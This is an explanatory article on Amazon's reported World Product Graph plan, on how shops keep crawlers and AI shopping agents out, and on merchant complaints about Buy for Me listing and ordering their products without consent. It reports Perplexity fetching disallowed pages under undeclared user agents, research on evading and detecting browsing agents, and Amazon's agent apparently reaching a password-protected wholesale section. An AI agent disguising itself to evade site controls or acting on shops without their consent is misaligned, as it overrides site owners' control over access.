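# Amazon's plan to crawl other retailers' websites while blocking outside AI agents from its own

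## How product data is collected and how shops keep software out

Amazon has drawn up a plan for a database of virtually every item on sale in the world, which it would fill partly by crawling other retailers' websites. Reuters reported the plan on 13 November 2026 in a story that The Jerusalem Post published as *Amazon plans to own international product data, battle AI shopping agents*. But Amazon keeps other companies' shopping software out of its own store. InternetUA's *Таємний план Amazon* (2026) reports that the company blocked two AI assistants, Meta's Muse and Elon Musk's Grok, in September 2026.

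One company can get another's product data in three ways. The seller can supply it by agreement, in a structured file or connection called a product feed. A crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically and in bulk, can copy it from public pages. An AI agent, software that carries out a task for one user, can read it while helping that user shop. Crawlers and agents are both usually called "bots", though the difference between them matters a good deal to the shop.

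A hypothetical shop's page for a steel kettle shows a price of $45, a note that 12 are left, four photographs, a description and 212 customer reviews. One reviewer mentions that the kettle takes the same limescale filter as the maker's previous model.

### Three routes to one kettle

A product feed is the tidiest way to collect product data. OpenAI's *Product feed schema*, the format in which merchants send their catalogues to the maker of ChatGPT, has nine basic fields for each item: identifier, title, description, web address, brand, seller, image, availability and price. Two more fields give countries. The shop reports stock by choosing from a short list of values, such as "in_stock" and "backorder", so the feed doesn't show how many items are left. Extra photographs are optional. The format has fields for the average rating and the number of reviews, but not for the text of the reviews.

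A shop knows who receives its product feed. It can withdraw a product by changing one value, or stop sending the feed altogether. But it has to keep the feed current, because a price change on the page does not reach the file until a person or program updates it. Google's *Product data specification* lets merchants avoid this work by allowing Google to update the feed from structured data, the machine-readable labels in the code of their own pages. A shop can therefore supply a feed and also consent to automated reading of its pages.

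A crawler needs no such arrangement. It fetches a page, follows the links on it, and returns later to check for changes. From the kettle page, it can collect whatever an anonymous visitor would see: the price, the 12 left in stock, all four photographs, the description, and the reviews, including comments about the filter. It can't collect customer account information, and its copy is out of date as soon as any of the collected details change.

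Every request to a shop's website comes from a network address and carries a user agent string, the name by which a browser, crawler or agent identifies itself. Google says sites can recognise its crawlers by this string, the source address and the hostname registered for that address. The string alone is weak evidence because anyone can put "Googlebot" in it, but the address is much harder to fake. A shop can therefore identify a crawler fairly confidently if its operator wants to be recognised, but much less confidently otherwise.

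Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy the kettle if it can arrive by Friday. If she has given the agent access to her account, it can read the public page as well as the delivery date for her address, any member discount, and her past orders. Amazon's own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, also uses account data. When Amazon launched the assistant in May 2026, it said the assistant can search a customer's past orders, refill the cart from them, and buy some products from other stores using the customer's primary address and credit card.

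Here the shop knows exactly who the customer is but may know nothing about the software. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) explain in *FP-Agent* that many browsing agents run in browsers built on the same base as Google's Chrome and send the same generic user agent string. Some run on the user's own computer, so their requests come from a home network like anybody else's. Others include their name in the string. For example, Google uses Google-Agent for agents on its own servers, and its string looks like an ordinary Chrome browser's with the agent's name added.

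Some chatbot traffic is hard to classify as coming from either a crawler or an agent. When someone asks a chatbot which kettle to buy, the chatbot may fetch a shop's page on the spot, without logging in. A person triggers the fetch, but no person looks at the page. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) cites figures from Cloudflare, a company whose network stands between many websites and their visitors, that show this traffic grew more than fifteenfold during 2025.

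### Defences, from the weakest up

The mildest thing a shop can do is to publish a file named robots.txt at the top level of its site. Martijn Koster defined the format in 1994, and Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *RFC 9309*, later wrote it up as an internet standard. The kettle shop's file might read:

```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /reviews/

User-agent: *
Disallow: /account/
```

In the first two lines, the shop asks the crawler named ExampleBot not to fetch any address on the site that begins with /reviews/. The asterisk stands for all crawlers that the file does not name. Because ExampleBot has its own group of rules, it ignores the general group and is free to fetch /account/. Where an "allow" and a "disallow" rule both match an address, the longer rule applies, so a shop can close a whole directory and reopen a single page inside it. Crawlers may use a saved copy of the file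 for up to 24 hours, so a new ban can take a day to reach them.

A crawler finds the group of robots.txt rules that applies to it by looking for its own name, which it should also include in its user agent string, so a shop can single out only software whose name it knows. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) combined four sources into a list of 63 AI user agents. *The case for the robots exclusion protocol*, a workshop paper, suggests letting shops address whole categories of crawlers, such as "SEARCH" or "GENAI". Shops would then not need a list of names, but they would still rely on crawler operators to put themselves in the right category.

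It would also still rely on crawlers' goodwill. The standard says crawlers are "requested to honor" its rules, which are "not a form of access authorization". Nothing on the shop's server enforces them, so a crawler that never opens the file can still fetch the kettle page. *terms.txt* (2026) recounts that in August 2025 Cloudflare documented the AI search company Perplexity using undeclared user agents and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had disallowed its declared crawler. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that a step Amazon itself took is likewise not legally binding and that the bots in question can ignore it.

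Even companies that follow robots.txt disagree about when it applies. Google says its common crawlers always respect the file, but its user-triggered fetchers, which include Google-Agent, generally ignore it because a user asked for the page. OpenAI similarly says the rules "may not apply" to fetches started by a ChatGPT user. Anthropic says its bots respect the file and makes no exception for such fetches. *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, which collects the OpenAI and Anthropic positions, leans towards Anthropic's because the fetcher, unlike a browser, hands the page to software, arguably making it the kind of client the file is for. That argument is reasonable for a chatbot that reads forty kettle pages and reports back, but it seems weaker for an agent that clicks through a checkout while its user watches.

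A shop's terms of use can also forbid what robots.txt only discourages, and one clause can cover every automated tool without naming each one. Amazon calls its terms the Conditions of Use. Such terms are most clearly binding on people who have accepted them, as customers do when they open an account. A crawler can read a product page without opening an account or clicking to accept anything, and whether its operator has agreed to the terms is then a legal question. Terms don't block requests, but they give the shop a reason to close an account or sue.

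Bot detection is the first of these measures that turns software away. The shop, or a firm it pays, examines each visit and lets it through, slows it down, blocks it or makes the visitor solve a puzzle. The simplest clues are the network address, the user agent string and the rate of requests. Software can fake the string, so detection systems also use the visitor's behaviour on the page and the browser's fingerprint, a combination of details such as screen resolution, time zone and installed plugins. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) looks for differences between agents in the timing of their traffic and in how they set up their connections.

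A crawler that takes 50,000 product pages in an afternoon is easy to spot, though a slow one that spreads its requests over many addresses is less obvious. An agent buying one kettle is harder to spot. Wang and colleagues built a test website and sent seven browsing agents to it, among them OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. Each agent made 1,000 visits, divided between booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum, and 56 students did the same tasks for comparison. Browser fingerprints were of limited use because several agents shared the same one, but the agents behaved differently from people. Some pasted text where a person would type it, and some jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A classifier trained on these features detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught one.

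The classifier did well, but on a site its makers had built and against seven agents as they were at the time. Developers could teach an agent to move a mouse like a person, and Wang and colleagues think future agents may well behave more like humans. The Cloudflare figure probably matters more to a shop today.

Shops also block software that identifies itself. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) tested 555 sites of merchants that two payment processors name as clients. They used a simple bot that gave its own name and its operator's, and an automated browser with the same label. At 105 sites, neither could read even the home page. Among retail sites, the share was 29%. These client lists are not a random sample of shops, but together with the Cloudflare result, the finding suggests that a developer who labels an agent honestly risks a refusal that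 an unlabelled agent might well escape. One proposed remedy, Web Bot Auth, lets bots sign their requests cryptographically so that shops can admit the ones they trust and detect impostors, but it does not address bots that don't sign.

A login wall is stronger still, because a crawler without an account can't get past it. Koster and colleagues advise sites that want to control access to use real authentication rather than robots.txt, which publicly lists the paths a site wants left alone. But a shop can hardly put its product pages behind a login, because search engines and casual shoppers would no longer see them. Retailers mostly keep the wall for accounts, orders and payment. It does little against an agent whose user has signed in, because it checks the person and not the software. To keep that agent out, the shop has to rely on detection or on its terms.

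As a last resort, a shop in the United States can sue for breach of its terms or under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against accessing computers without authorization. If the shop wins a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while the case is pending, the other company has to obey even if its software could get past every technical barrier. Suing takes time and money, and the shop has to be able to identify the defendant. The law is also far from clear, and de Valois-Franklin and colleagues call it "unsettled".

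### What a product graph adds to a list

A company that had collected data on the kettle and a few million other products would have a very long list, with the kettle in one row, the limescale filter in another, and nothing connecting them. A product graph is a database that stores the connections too. *Inferring Networks of Substitutable and Complementary Products* (2015) defines each product as a node and each relationship between products as an edge, a line from one node to another. Here the edge would run from the kettle to the filter and mean "takes this filter". The previous kettle has an edge to the same filter. A shopper who owns the old kettle and a drawer full of filters could then find out which new kettle takes them, which is impossible from any single row of the list.

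Properties can be nodes as well. In an example from Amazon Science's *Building product graphs automatically*, the relation "has_volume" links a bag of coffee to "16 ounces". *AutoPKG* (2026), which describes software for building such graphs, adds a layer of product types, each with its own permitted attributes. For example, the software could accept a RAM capacity for a desktop computer but reject one that a garbled web page listed for a kettle.

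Filling in the edges is hard because sellers seldom record them in a form a machine can use. Film databases need only a few relations, such as who directed what, but a shop needs wattage for electronics and flavour for sweets, and the list grows with every new type of product. Much of the useful information is in ordinary prose. Amazon Science gives the example of a coffee mug that gets too hot to hold, which a buyer might learn only from a review. *Inferring Networks of Substitutable and Complementary Products* reports that the most useful source for finding substitutes and complements was the text attached to each product, including reviews. OpenAI's feed format leaves out that part of the kettle page, so a company that wanted the filter edge would have some reason to read the page itself.

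Amazon has been collecting and organising product data for years. Its AutoKnow system, which draws on catalogue entries, reviews and customers' behaviour, increased the number of facts in the company's graph of groceries, beauty, baby and health products by almost 200%. It identified product types with 87.7% accuracy. Amazon has also long wanted to cover products beyond its own store. The abstract of *Challenges and Innovations in Building a Product Knowledge Graph*, a 2017 talk, describes Amazon building a graph "for all products in the world", and Amazon's *Making search easier*, from about a year later, names "the Internet at large" as a source alongside the company's own product pages. More recently, Amazon advertised for a manager to lead its Catalog Product Graph, which is intended to capture relations such as compatible accessories, bundles and successive generations of a product.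 The advertisement lists shopping by AI agents as one of the uses.

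## The World Product Graph document and the reactions to it

Amazon calls the planned database World Product Graph. The idea goes back at least to the 2017 talk *Challenges and Innovations in Building a Product Knowledge Graph*. In November 2026, Reuters added a possible date, a department, the names of some brands and an outline of how Amazon would get the data.

### A press release for an unfinished product

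Reuters based its story on an internal document and unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to the copy of the story in The Jerusalem Post, the document is what Amazon calls a PR/FAQ, short for "press release and frequently asked questions". This is usually a six-page prose memo that makes the case for a new product or service. Staff write it early in a project, wording the press release as though the product were ready for customers and answering questions that customers and colleagues would probably ask. A manager who finds the press release dull can drop the idea before anyone has built anything, and many of these memos never lead to a launch.

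The document is written as a press release, which needs a date, so the one it carries, 1 October 2027, is not quite a schedule. Reuters calls the date aspirational. Its reporters could not determine whether it was realistic or whether Amazon would carry out the plan at all.

According to the document, the project belongs to Amazon's Selection & Catalog Systems unit, under vice president Robert Tekiela. He did not respond to Reuters. The evidence that anyone is working on it comes from the unnamed people, one of whom said Amazon was reassigning staff to start the project. Companies don't usually reassign staff for a brainstorm, so this is significant evidence, but it comes from only one person. The people also said that Amazon could change or abandon the plan for financial or other reasons.

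The job advertisement for a manager of the Catalog Product Graph supports the same conclusion. Amazon says it wants a "single-threaded leader", company jargon for a manager whose only duty is one project. Any link between that project and World Product Graph is a guess, because Amazon would have good reasons to connect the products in its own catalogue even if it never looked at anyone else's.

Amazon told Reuters that "draft, outdated documents often paint an incomplete picture" and that a brainstorming document "doesn't necessarily reflect our current plans". It added that it is always working on ways to make its catalogue comprehensive, accurate and helpful. In the passage that Reuters quotes, Amazon does not dispute that the document is genuine, say that it has dropped the plan or rule out crawling other retailers' websites. The phrase "doesn't necessarily" is consistent with Amazon having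 either shelved the plan or expanded it.

Other outlets dropped some of these cautions when they retold the story. *Секретный план* (2026), from the Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ, presents 1 October 2027 as the intended launch date, and InternetUA says that "sources", in the plural, confirmed the staff moves. *亚马逊被曝酝酿“世界商品图谱”计划 拟收录全球几乎所有在售商品数据* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, stays closer to the original and describes the plan as still at the idea stage and not certain to go ahead.

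### Brands by agreement, other shops by crawler

According to the document, World Product Graph "depends on discovering how brands organize their products on their own websites". Amazon would learn this from product data that some brands and retailers would send it continuously, and from its own crawls of other retailers' websites.

The wording suggests that Amazon mainly wants the connections between products. A brand's website typically sorts its range into families, lists the spare parts for each model and shows which model replaced which. If the maker of the steel kettle lists the same limescale filter under both the new kettle and the old one, a crawler can use those two pages to connect the filter to both kettles in the graph. Prices and stock levels on a rival shop's pages are more useful for competing with that shop than for answering a question about filters, but a crawler that fetched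 the pages would collect them anyway.

According to the document, Amazon has already signed up Coca-Cola and Bayer, among others, to contribute data, and has held a "CEO-level P&G/Amazon summit" for a trial with Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company behind Pampers and Gillette. None of the three companies responded to Reuters. Their silence matters more than usual because the press release in a PR/FAQ describes the day of the launch, when the first partners would be in place, so a sentence about partners could describe what Amazon hopes will happen. Reuters treats the agreements as already made, and a summit of chief executives would be an odd thing to make up, but nobody outside Amazon has confirmed the agreements or the summit.

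The accounts also differ on how far the Procter & Gamble trial has progressed. InternetUA reports that Amazon is already testing the arrangement, while 东方财富网 describes the two companies meeting to discuss a pilot. Reuters' wording is consistent with either account.

These companies might agree because they make goods that other companies sell. Coca-Cola, for example, gains if every shop has the right can sizes and ingredients. Retailers have more to lose, because their descriptions, photographs and customer reviews are part of the reason people visit their sites. The Jerusalem Post, in its copy of the story, notes that a complete World Product Graph could draw shoppers away from rival sites with far less data. A large competitor that sent Amazon a feed would be helping Amazon take its shoppers. Some smaller shops might share their data to reach Amazon's customers, since Amazon already shows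 other shops' goods through Shop Direct and Buy for Me. Crawling is the obvious way to get data from retailers that would refuse, which is presumably why the plan includes it.

Reuters could not determine how Amazon would crawl the sites or whether it would need permission in every case. The method would matter to shops, because if Amazon's crawler shared a name with one that a shop wanted to admit, the shop could not block one without blocking the other. How often the crawler visited would also matter, and would depend on what it collected. A crawler recording which products go together, such as a kettle and the filter that fits it, could visit rarely because those facts seldom change, but one collecting prices would have to return constantly. Whether Amazon would ask for permission is a separate question from whether the law requires it to.

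The sources in the plan would not fully address the problem it is meant to solve. The World Product Graph document describes the problem as shoppers now finding their answers on brand websites, third-party review sites and tech forums. Brands' contributions would cover the first of these, and retailers' pages would add their customers' reviews. Neither would supply forum posts, such as one explaining that an old filter fits a new kettle if you trim the rubber seal. Amazon would have to crawl or license the forums as well, or do without the kind of knowledge that often sends people there.

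### Why Amazon would want it

The World Product Graph document argues that Amazon can't be the default place for every purchase if customers have to go to Google, brands' own sites and review sites to research "product relationships". The owner of the old kettle, with her drawer full of filters, is one of these customers. She would happily buy from Amazon once she knew which new kettle takes her filters, but she has to find that out somewhere else.

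Reuters sets this beside figures from a 2025 research report by the bank Morgan Stanley on where online shoppers begin:

| Starting point | When researching products | When they know what they want |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 16% | 41% |
| Google | 57% | 23% |
| Walmart | not given | 18% |

Morgan Stanley's figures fit the complaint well. Amazon is far ahead among people who have decided what to buy and far behind among those who haven't. But the figures only measure where people start shopping. Someone can spend an hour on Google and then buy the kettle on Amazon, and if most people do that, starting elsewhere costs Amazon little. Amazon loses more from people who come across another shop on the way and buy there, and the figures don't show how many do.

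People may also start on Google for reasons that a bigger Amazon database wouldn't change. Some do it from habit. Others may trust a search engine more than a shop to tell them about products that the shop doesn't sell or would rather they didn't buy. To attract them, Amazon would have to be both impartial and well informed. If its assistant recommended a $45 kettle from another retailer over a $60 one in Amazon's own warehouse, some of those shoppers might start searching on Amazon first.

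#### Mistakes by the assistant

The plan is also meant to fix Amazon's own AI. According to ПРАЙМ's summary of the document, many answers from Rufus, the shopping assistant that Alexa for Shopping replaced in May 2026, are factually wrong or incomplete, and customers don't have the expertise to notice. A customer who asks whether a filter fits, for example, can't tell a confident wrong answer from a right one until the parcel arrives.

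Amazon replied that the quality data in the document were considerably out of date and that the assistant's accuracy is about 97%. InternetUA reports the same figure. Neither outlet defines accuracy, so Amazon's figure is hard to compare with the document's data. An answer that is incomplete but not false might count as a failure in the document and a success in Amazon's figure. The assistant could also reach 97% while doing badly on compatibility questions if most questions are easy, such as whether a mug can go in the dishwasher. Even if the figure is right, the assistant gives 30,000 wrong answers for every million questions.

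The name Rufus gives Amazon's objection some support. If the writers themselves used it, they probably wrote the document, or at least that part of it, before May 2026. The complaint about quality would then be old, but that would not show whether Amazon still wants the database.

A graph would not end the mistakes either, because software that builds one, such as Amazon's AutoKnow, also makes errors. Data that Bayer supplies about its own medicines should be better than anything a crawler infers from a chemist's website, so the quality of the assistant's answers would depend partly on how much of the graph's data came from agreements.

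#### Cheaper answers

The database could also reduce costs by letting the assistant run on cheaper models, according to *Amazon's Plan to Index the World's Online Shopping Data* (2026), a summary on the technology news site Slashdot. InternetUA adds that Rufus needs a lot of computing power.

The likely explanation is that the hard work is done earlier, when the graph is built. Without a graph, an assistant that gets the filter question has to find the relevant pages, read them and work out whether the part fits, then repeat this for the next customer who asks. That takes a capable model and a lot of text. If the edge is already in the graph, the assistant can look it up, and a small model can turn it into a sentence.

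Amazon would still pay to read each page, but only once and again whenever the page changed, instead of once for each question. This would save money on a popular kettle but waste it on a replacement hinge that nobody asks about. The plan covers virtually every item on sale anywhere, and shoppers rarely ask about most of them, so the overall saving is uncertain. Amazon could limit the waste by crawling popular products first.

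#### Competition from outside agents

According to 东方财富网, the unnamed people said Amazon's executives were increasingly wary of outside shopping assistants, which they feared would lead users to other websites with fuller product information. If Amazon had the world's largest product database, agents would have to look for goods there instead of on other retailers' sites. This would also help protect Amazon's fast-growing advertising business.

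In public, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has sounded calmer. *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy says he isn't worried* (Moore, 2026) reported at the end of October that he was not concerned about shopping agents, which were "still not great". On the call about Amazon's third-quarter results, he said that few customers were buying much through agents yet. His remarks and the unnamed people's account can both be accurate, since agents may make up little of Amazon's trade now and still worry executives planning for 2028. A chief executive also has good reason not to sound alarmed on a call with investors.

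The worry has some basis. 东方财富网 reports that Meta's Muse has gained more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada since its launch in September, and cites a JPMorgan forecast that it could become the most used consumer AI application after ChatGPT. These figures don't contradict Jassy's point, because they don't measure how many people buy things through the assistant.

The argument about agents is harder to reconcile with Amazon's actions. An agent can only come to Amazon for product data if Amazon lets it in, and Amazon blocked Muse in the month it launched, blocked Grok at about the same time and is suing Perplexity. (InternetUA dates the Grok block to September, whereas 东方财富网 says the news of it emerged in October.) Amazon might intend to admit agents later on its own terms, perhaps for a fee or only if they use its checkout, and a database that no other shop could match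 would help it negotiate those terms. Or it might want the data mainly for Alexa for Shopping, so that its customers have less need for an outside agent. The second explanation fits the blocks better, though the first is closer to what the unnamed people said.

Advertising raises a similar difficulty, because sellers pay Amazon to show their products to people. An agent that searched the database and came back with one kettle might never show its user an advertisement, even if it relied heavily on Amazon's data. World Product Graph would therefore protect advertising mostly by keeping human shoppers on Amazon's pages, and only indirectly by attracting agents.

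### How people responded

The trade press quickly picked up the story, focusing on the project's scale and what it might mean for merchants. *Amazon is reportedly working on a database* (Chen, 2026), on the technology site Engadget, stressed that the database would include products Amazon doesn't sell. *Amazon will Daten zu jedem Produkt der Welt sammeln* (Seyfferth, 2026), published in the German web magazine Dr. Web the day the story appeared, discussed what merchants should now check.

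Slashdot readers were hostile. One was tired of AI presented as a primary source and was switching to a basic phone. Another said Amazon should first fix its product search, because it needed a decent programmer rather than more data. That objection is rude but fair, since adding other retailers' products won't help shoppers who can't find what they want among the products Amazon already lists.

No named retailer, independent analyst or lawyer is known to have commented on the plan, and the three brands in the document have not commented either. Their silence does not show that they are indifferent. Amazon has not announced anything, and retailers can hardly complain about a crawler that has not yet visited their sites. Brands that depend on Amazon for sales have another reason to say nothing.

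The coverage also said little about the contradiction between crawling other shops and blocking outside software. InternetUA and 东方财富网 both mention the crawling and the blocks in the same articles, but they treat the blocks as a sign of how seriously Amazon takes the threat from agents. Neither points out that Amazon would be doing to other shops something close to what it forbids on its own site.

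Others had made that charge about Amazon's existing programmes before Reuters published its story. In January, SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that Buy for Me takes product details from brands' public websites "despite objecting strongly" to other companies' scraping of Amazon's listings. PPC Land's *amazon ai scraping project creates unauthorized listings for small brands*, an article about Amazon's scraping project Starfish, went further and referred to "perceived hypocrisy". According to the article, Amazon treats its own product data as a proprietary asset and independent retailers' data as a public resource. This is an inference from Amazon's conduct, as Amazon is not known to have stated such a position. The comparison is fairly direct where both sides use crawlers, but looser for agents such as Muse or Comet, which act for a particular customer.

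The closest thing to an expert assessment also predates the story. In March, Juozas Kaziukėnas, an independent e-commerce analyst, told Modern Retail (2026) that Shop Direct seemed designed mainly to improve Amazon's own product data and make it easier to gather information from across the web. He saw no clear benefit to merchants. A remark from Amazon's side in the same article somewhat supports him, since the speaker wanted Rufus to be "aware of what's available in the world of e-commerce". If Kaziukėnas is right, Amazon was already collecting data on other shops' products months before World Product Graph became public.

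## Shop Direct and Buy for Me: other shops' products listed on Amazon

Two features of Amazon's store already show customers what other retailers sell, so Amazon doesn't need World Product Graph for that. Shop Direct lists another retailer's product in Amazon's search results and links to that retailer's website. Buy for Me lists the product in the same way, but Amazon's software buys it from the retailer's website for the customer. Amazon has taken listings for both from retailers' public pages, and some small shops learned of this only when strange orders began to arrive.

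### From a search to an order

If the shop with the $45 kettle has never sold anything through Amazon, Amazon has to collect the kettle's details before customers can find it there. Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that 'Buy For Me' is featuring their products* (2026) cites Amazon's information page for merchants, where Amazon says the description, images, price and ratings come from the merchant's own site. Amazon refreshes them regularly and "may modify these for display". The technology news site GeekWire adds that the product and price information is public. This part of the process is crawling, because no shopper is waiting while Amazon gathers the information.

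A customer then searches Amazon for the kettle's brand. When Amazon announced Buy for Me in April 2025, products from other shops appeared in a separate section of the results, under the heading "Shop brand sites directly". They now carry the label "Shop Direct" and the shop's name.

If the customer taps the Shop Direct button, Amazon tells her she is leaving its store and sends her to the kettle shop's website. She pays there, and the shop treats her like any other visitor.

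If she taps Buy for Me, she stays on Amazon and confirms the delivery address, taxes, shipping fee and payment method on its usual checkout page. An AI agent then enters her name, address and card details in the checkout form on the shop's website. At launch, Amazon said the agent used its own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. The shop sends an order confirmation, and she can track the parcel in a separate tab of her Amazon account.

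The shop receives her name and postal address but not her own email address. EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Scrapes Listings, Places Orders on Indie Seller Stores* quotes Amazon as saying it creates a unique email address for each order and forwards messages in both directions. The shop can use this relay to tell her that her kettle has shipped, but it is less useful for selling her other products later, because Amazon says it may also cut down on "duplicative promotional emails".

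The shop handles delivery, returns, exchanges and customer service under both features. Amazon told The Verge in April 2025 that it took no cut of Buy for Me purchases, whereas independent merchants who sell in Amazon's store pay it a commission.

Amazon says it does not collect information about what customers do on a shop's website after following a Shop Direct link. It also prohibits using transaction information from Buy for Me to decide what to stock, how much to stock and what to charge in its own store. These promises cover customers' visits and orders, but not the descriptions, photographs and prices that Amazon collected to make the listings.

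### From 65,000 products to more than 100 million

Amazon began testing links to other shops in February 2025, according to the trade publication Retail Dive, and added Buy for Me two months later for some American users of its phone app. The Star's *Amazon AI tool blindsides merchants by offering products without their knowledge* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, gives Amazon's product figures for 2025. Amazon published the March 2026 figures itself. *Amazon Shop Direct* (Schock, 2026) summarises an announcement Amazon made in November.

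| Date | What was new | Amazon's figures |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Links to other shops | None given |
| April 2025 | Buy for Me | About 65,000 products in Buy for Me |
| November 2025 | No new feature | More than 500,000 products in Buy for Me |
| March 2026 | Product feeds from merchants | More than 100 million products from over 400,000 merchants, with tens of millions available through Buy for Me |
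| November 2026 | A free portal for merchants | Hundreds of millions of products discovered by tens of millions of customers since the launch |

The number of products in Buy for Me grew at least fortyfold between November 2025 and March 2026. Amazon gave the March totals in the same announcement that opened Shop Direct to product feeds, so most of the 400,000 merchants probably had not joined through a feed. Some may have made other arrangements with Amazon, but crawling is the most likely source of so many products.

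The last row of the table is harder to interpret because a product that customers have "discovered" may no longer be on the list. Schock also found no independent confirmation of the numbers. As of November 2026, both features were still available only to customers in the United States.

### The complaints of January 2026

Between Christmas and New Year, owners of small shops began discussing on social media orders they had received from email addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon". In the first full week of January, several news organisations reported their complaints. Bloomberg interviewed six owners and Modern Retail interviewed five, some of whom spoke to both. Retail Gazette's *Amazon accused of listing goods from other websites without consent* reports that four spoke to the Financial Times.

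The largest count comes from a survey that one of the owners, Angie Chua, set up for merchants who believed Amazon had listed their goods without consent. Modern Retail reported 145 responses. Bloomberg reported 187 merchants besides Chua, in a story that Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants' Products Without Their Consent* (2026) dates to 6 January. The survey can't show how common the problem was, because people chose whether to respond and nobody is known to have checked their answers. The true number of affected merchants is probably far higher than 187, since a shop that had received no orders and missed the posts would have had no reason to search for itself on Amazon.

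Several of the owners had stayed off Amazon on purpose. Amanda Stewart, who founded the children's clothing shop Mochi Kids in Salt Lake City, had ignored Amazon's invitations for years before finding her catalogue of 4,000 products there. Emi Moon, a digital artist in Cleveland, found everything from her shop there, including the gift cards. Emily Johnson, a Minneapolis goldsmith, showed screenshots of her logo and jewellery on Amazon to the Star Tribune newspaper.

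#### Wrong products and wrong prices

Sarah Burzio, who runs Hitchcock Paper Co in northern Virginia, didn't mind the odd orders at first because they brought her customers, but then some of them began to complain. One shopper ordered what looked on Amazon like a softball-sized stress ball and received a smaller one, the only size Burzio sells. She had filled the orders as she received them, but the customers wanted refunds from her.

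Other owners received orders for goods they had sold out of, or found the wrong prices on their listings. Amazon says it confirms that a product is in stock and correctly priced. According to EcomCrew's *Amazon's Shop Direct Expansion Catches Sellers Off Guard*, it does this before a Buy for Me listing goes live. That check would soon be out of date if the kettle shop sold its last 12 kettles the same afternoon.

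Sammy Gorin, an artist in New York who sells paper goods, used Buy for Me to purchase a product from the wholesale section of her own website. That section, where she keeps her wholesale prices, is password-protected, and retailers must send her a tax certificate before they can buy there. If ordinary shoppers could do the same as Gorin, they might avoid sales tax for which she would be liable, and her retail customers would see how much less shops pay. Her account is hard to reconcile with Amazon's statement that it uses public information, unless software could access some of the wholesale data in a way she hadn't intended.

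#### Payments and contracts

Users of Shopify, whose software runs many small online shops, also said it flagged Amazon's automated orders as possible fraud. In a post included in Value Added Resource's *Amazon's "Buy For Me" Agentic AI Sparks Backlash*, one merchant complained that Amazon listed the shop's products at a markup and then used customers' credit cards on the shop's website. The merchant feared chargebacks, in which a cardholder disputes a payment and the bank takes the money back from the shop, and estimated the total exposure at just under $10,000. The alleged markup is odd if Amazon takes no cut, although an outdated or misread price could look like a markup.

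Better software might have prevented the mix-up over the stress ball, but accurate listings also caused trouble for Mochi Kids. The shop sells goods from other independent brands, some of which forbid their retailers to sell on Amazon. One of these brands found its products there and contacted Stewart, who had to convince it that she had not listed them.

### Angie Chua's listings

The best-documented case is Chua's. She founded the stationery brand Bobo Design Studio in California in 2016 and had never sold on Amazon. She learned that Buy for Me existed in late December 2025, when she noticed a run of unusual orders in her Shopify account. They came from Buy for Me addresses, and many were for products that had sold out or that she no longer made.

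She looked herself up on Amazon and found her catalogue. The listing for one vinyl sticker showed a photograph of trousers. "I don't sell pants," she told Modern Retail. Amazon says it does not generate AI images of brands' products, and nobody has explained where the photograph came from.

Chua cancelled several of the orders and refunded the customers. It isn't clear how Amazon's agent managed to order products that she had already removed from her website, since a shop's checkout would normally reject such orders. Her Instagram video about the experience, posted on 28 December, had nearly 16,000 likes by 6 January. Stewart, Moon and Chelsea Ward, founder of the stationery brand Sketchy Notions, all found their own products listed on Amazon after the video appeared.

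Chua asked Amazon to remove her products by writing to an email address on its information page. She told CNBC that the removal took several days, according to PaymentsJournal's *Retailers Fight Back Against Amazon's AI Shopping Program*. Karla Hackman, a jeweller in Santa Fe, wrote to Amazon on a Saturday, and her pieces were gone by Tuesday.

After Amazon told Chua that it had taken down her listings, she still found incomplete pages with jumbled titles and descriptions made of search keywords from her original text. She worried that these pages would draw people searching for her products away from her own website. By early January she had consulted an intellectual property lawyer, though she is not known to have sued.

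### Amazon's reply and later changes

In similar statements to several news organisations, Amazon described Shop Direct and Buy for Me as tests that help customers find products not sold in its store and help businesses reach new customers. It said that feedback had been positive and that it would promptly remove any business that opted out by email. Amazon spokesperson Maxine Tagay did not tell Bloomberg why the company had enrolled sellers without notifying them.

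In its original announcement in April 2025, Amazon said that brands "have the choice if they want to participate", which a shop owner could easily have read as a promise to ask first. The Verge reported at the time that Amazon would let companies opt out, and that is the choice Amazon ended up offering.

The main benefit Amazon claims for the features is "incremental sales", which a shop would not otherwise have made. Burzio's first reaction and the lack of a commission give this claim some support, but the figures are less impressive. Mochi Kids had 4,000 products on display and received about 16 orders from November to early January. In March 2026 Amazon said it had referred customers to products in other stores millions of times. Even five million referrals would average only about a dozen for each of the 400,000 merchants, and not every referral leads to a purchase.

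It is also hard to tell which sales the shops would have made without Amazon. In its shopping guide, Amazon suggests trying Buy for Me with searches such as "Calpak backpack" and "Faherty sweater". Someone who types a brand's name already knows the brand and might have bought from its website anyway. An unknown stationery shop has more to gain, but only if its products appear in general searches for stationery.

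Since January, Amazon has added ways for shops to join deliberately. In March 2026 it began accepting product feeds through Feedonomics, Salsify and CEDCommerce, companies that already send merchants' catalogues to other partners. A feed updates the price and stock in real time, which should prevent many of the errors that merchants described. In November it added the Shop Direct Merchant Workspace, a portal where a shop confirms its website, connects its catalogue and sees which of its products are visible to customers. Amazon doesn't charge for the portal, though Schock points out that the feed companies may charge for their services.

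None of this is known to have changed how Amazon treats shops that do nothing. The March announcement directs merchants to a page that explains how to set up a feed or leave the programme, but it includes no commitment to ask shops before listing them. Schock writes that merchants using the portal can leave at any time, but does not report that unrequested listings have ended.

### Opting in and opting out

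In an opt-in programme, Amazon would list the kettle only after the shop agreed, whereas in an opt-out programme it lists the kettle until the shop objects. An owner who knows about the programme can eventually get what she wants under either rule. For owners who have never heard of it, probably the majority in January, the rule determines whether their products are listed.

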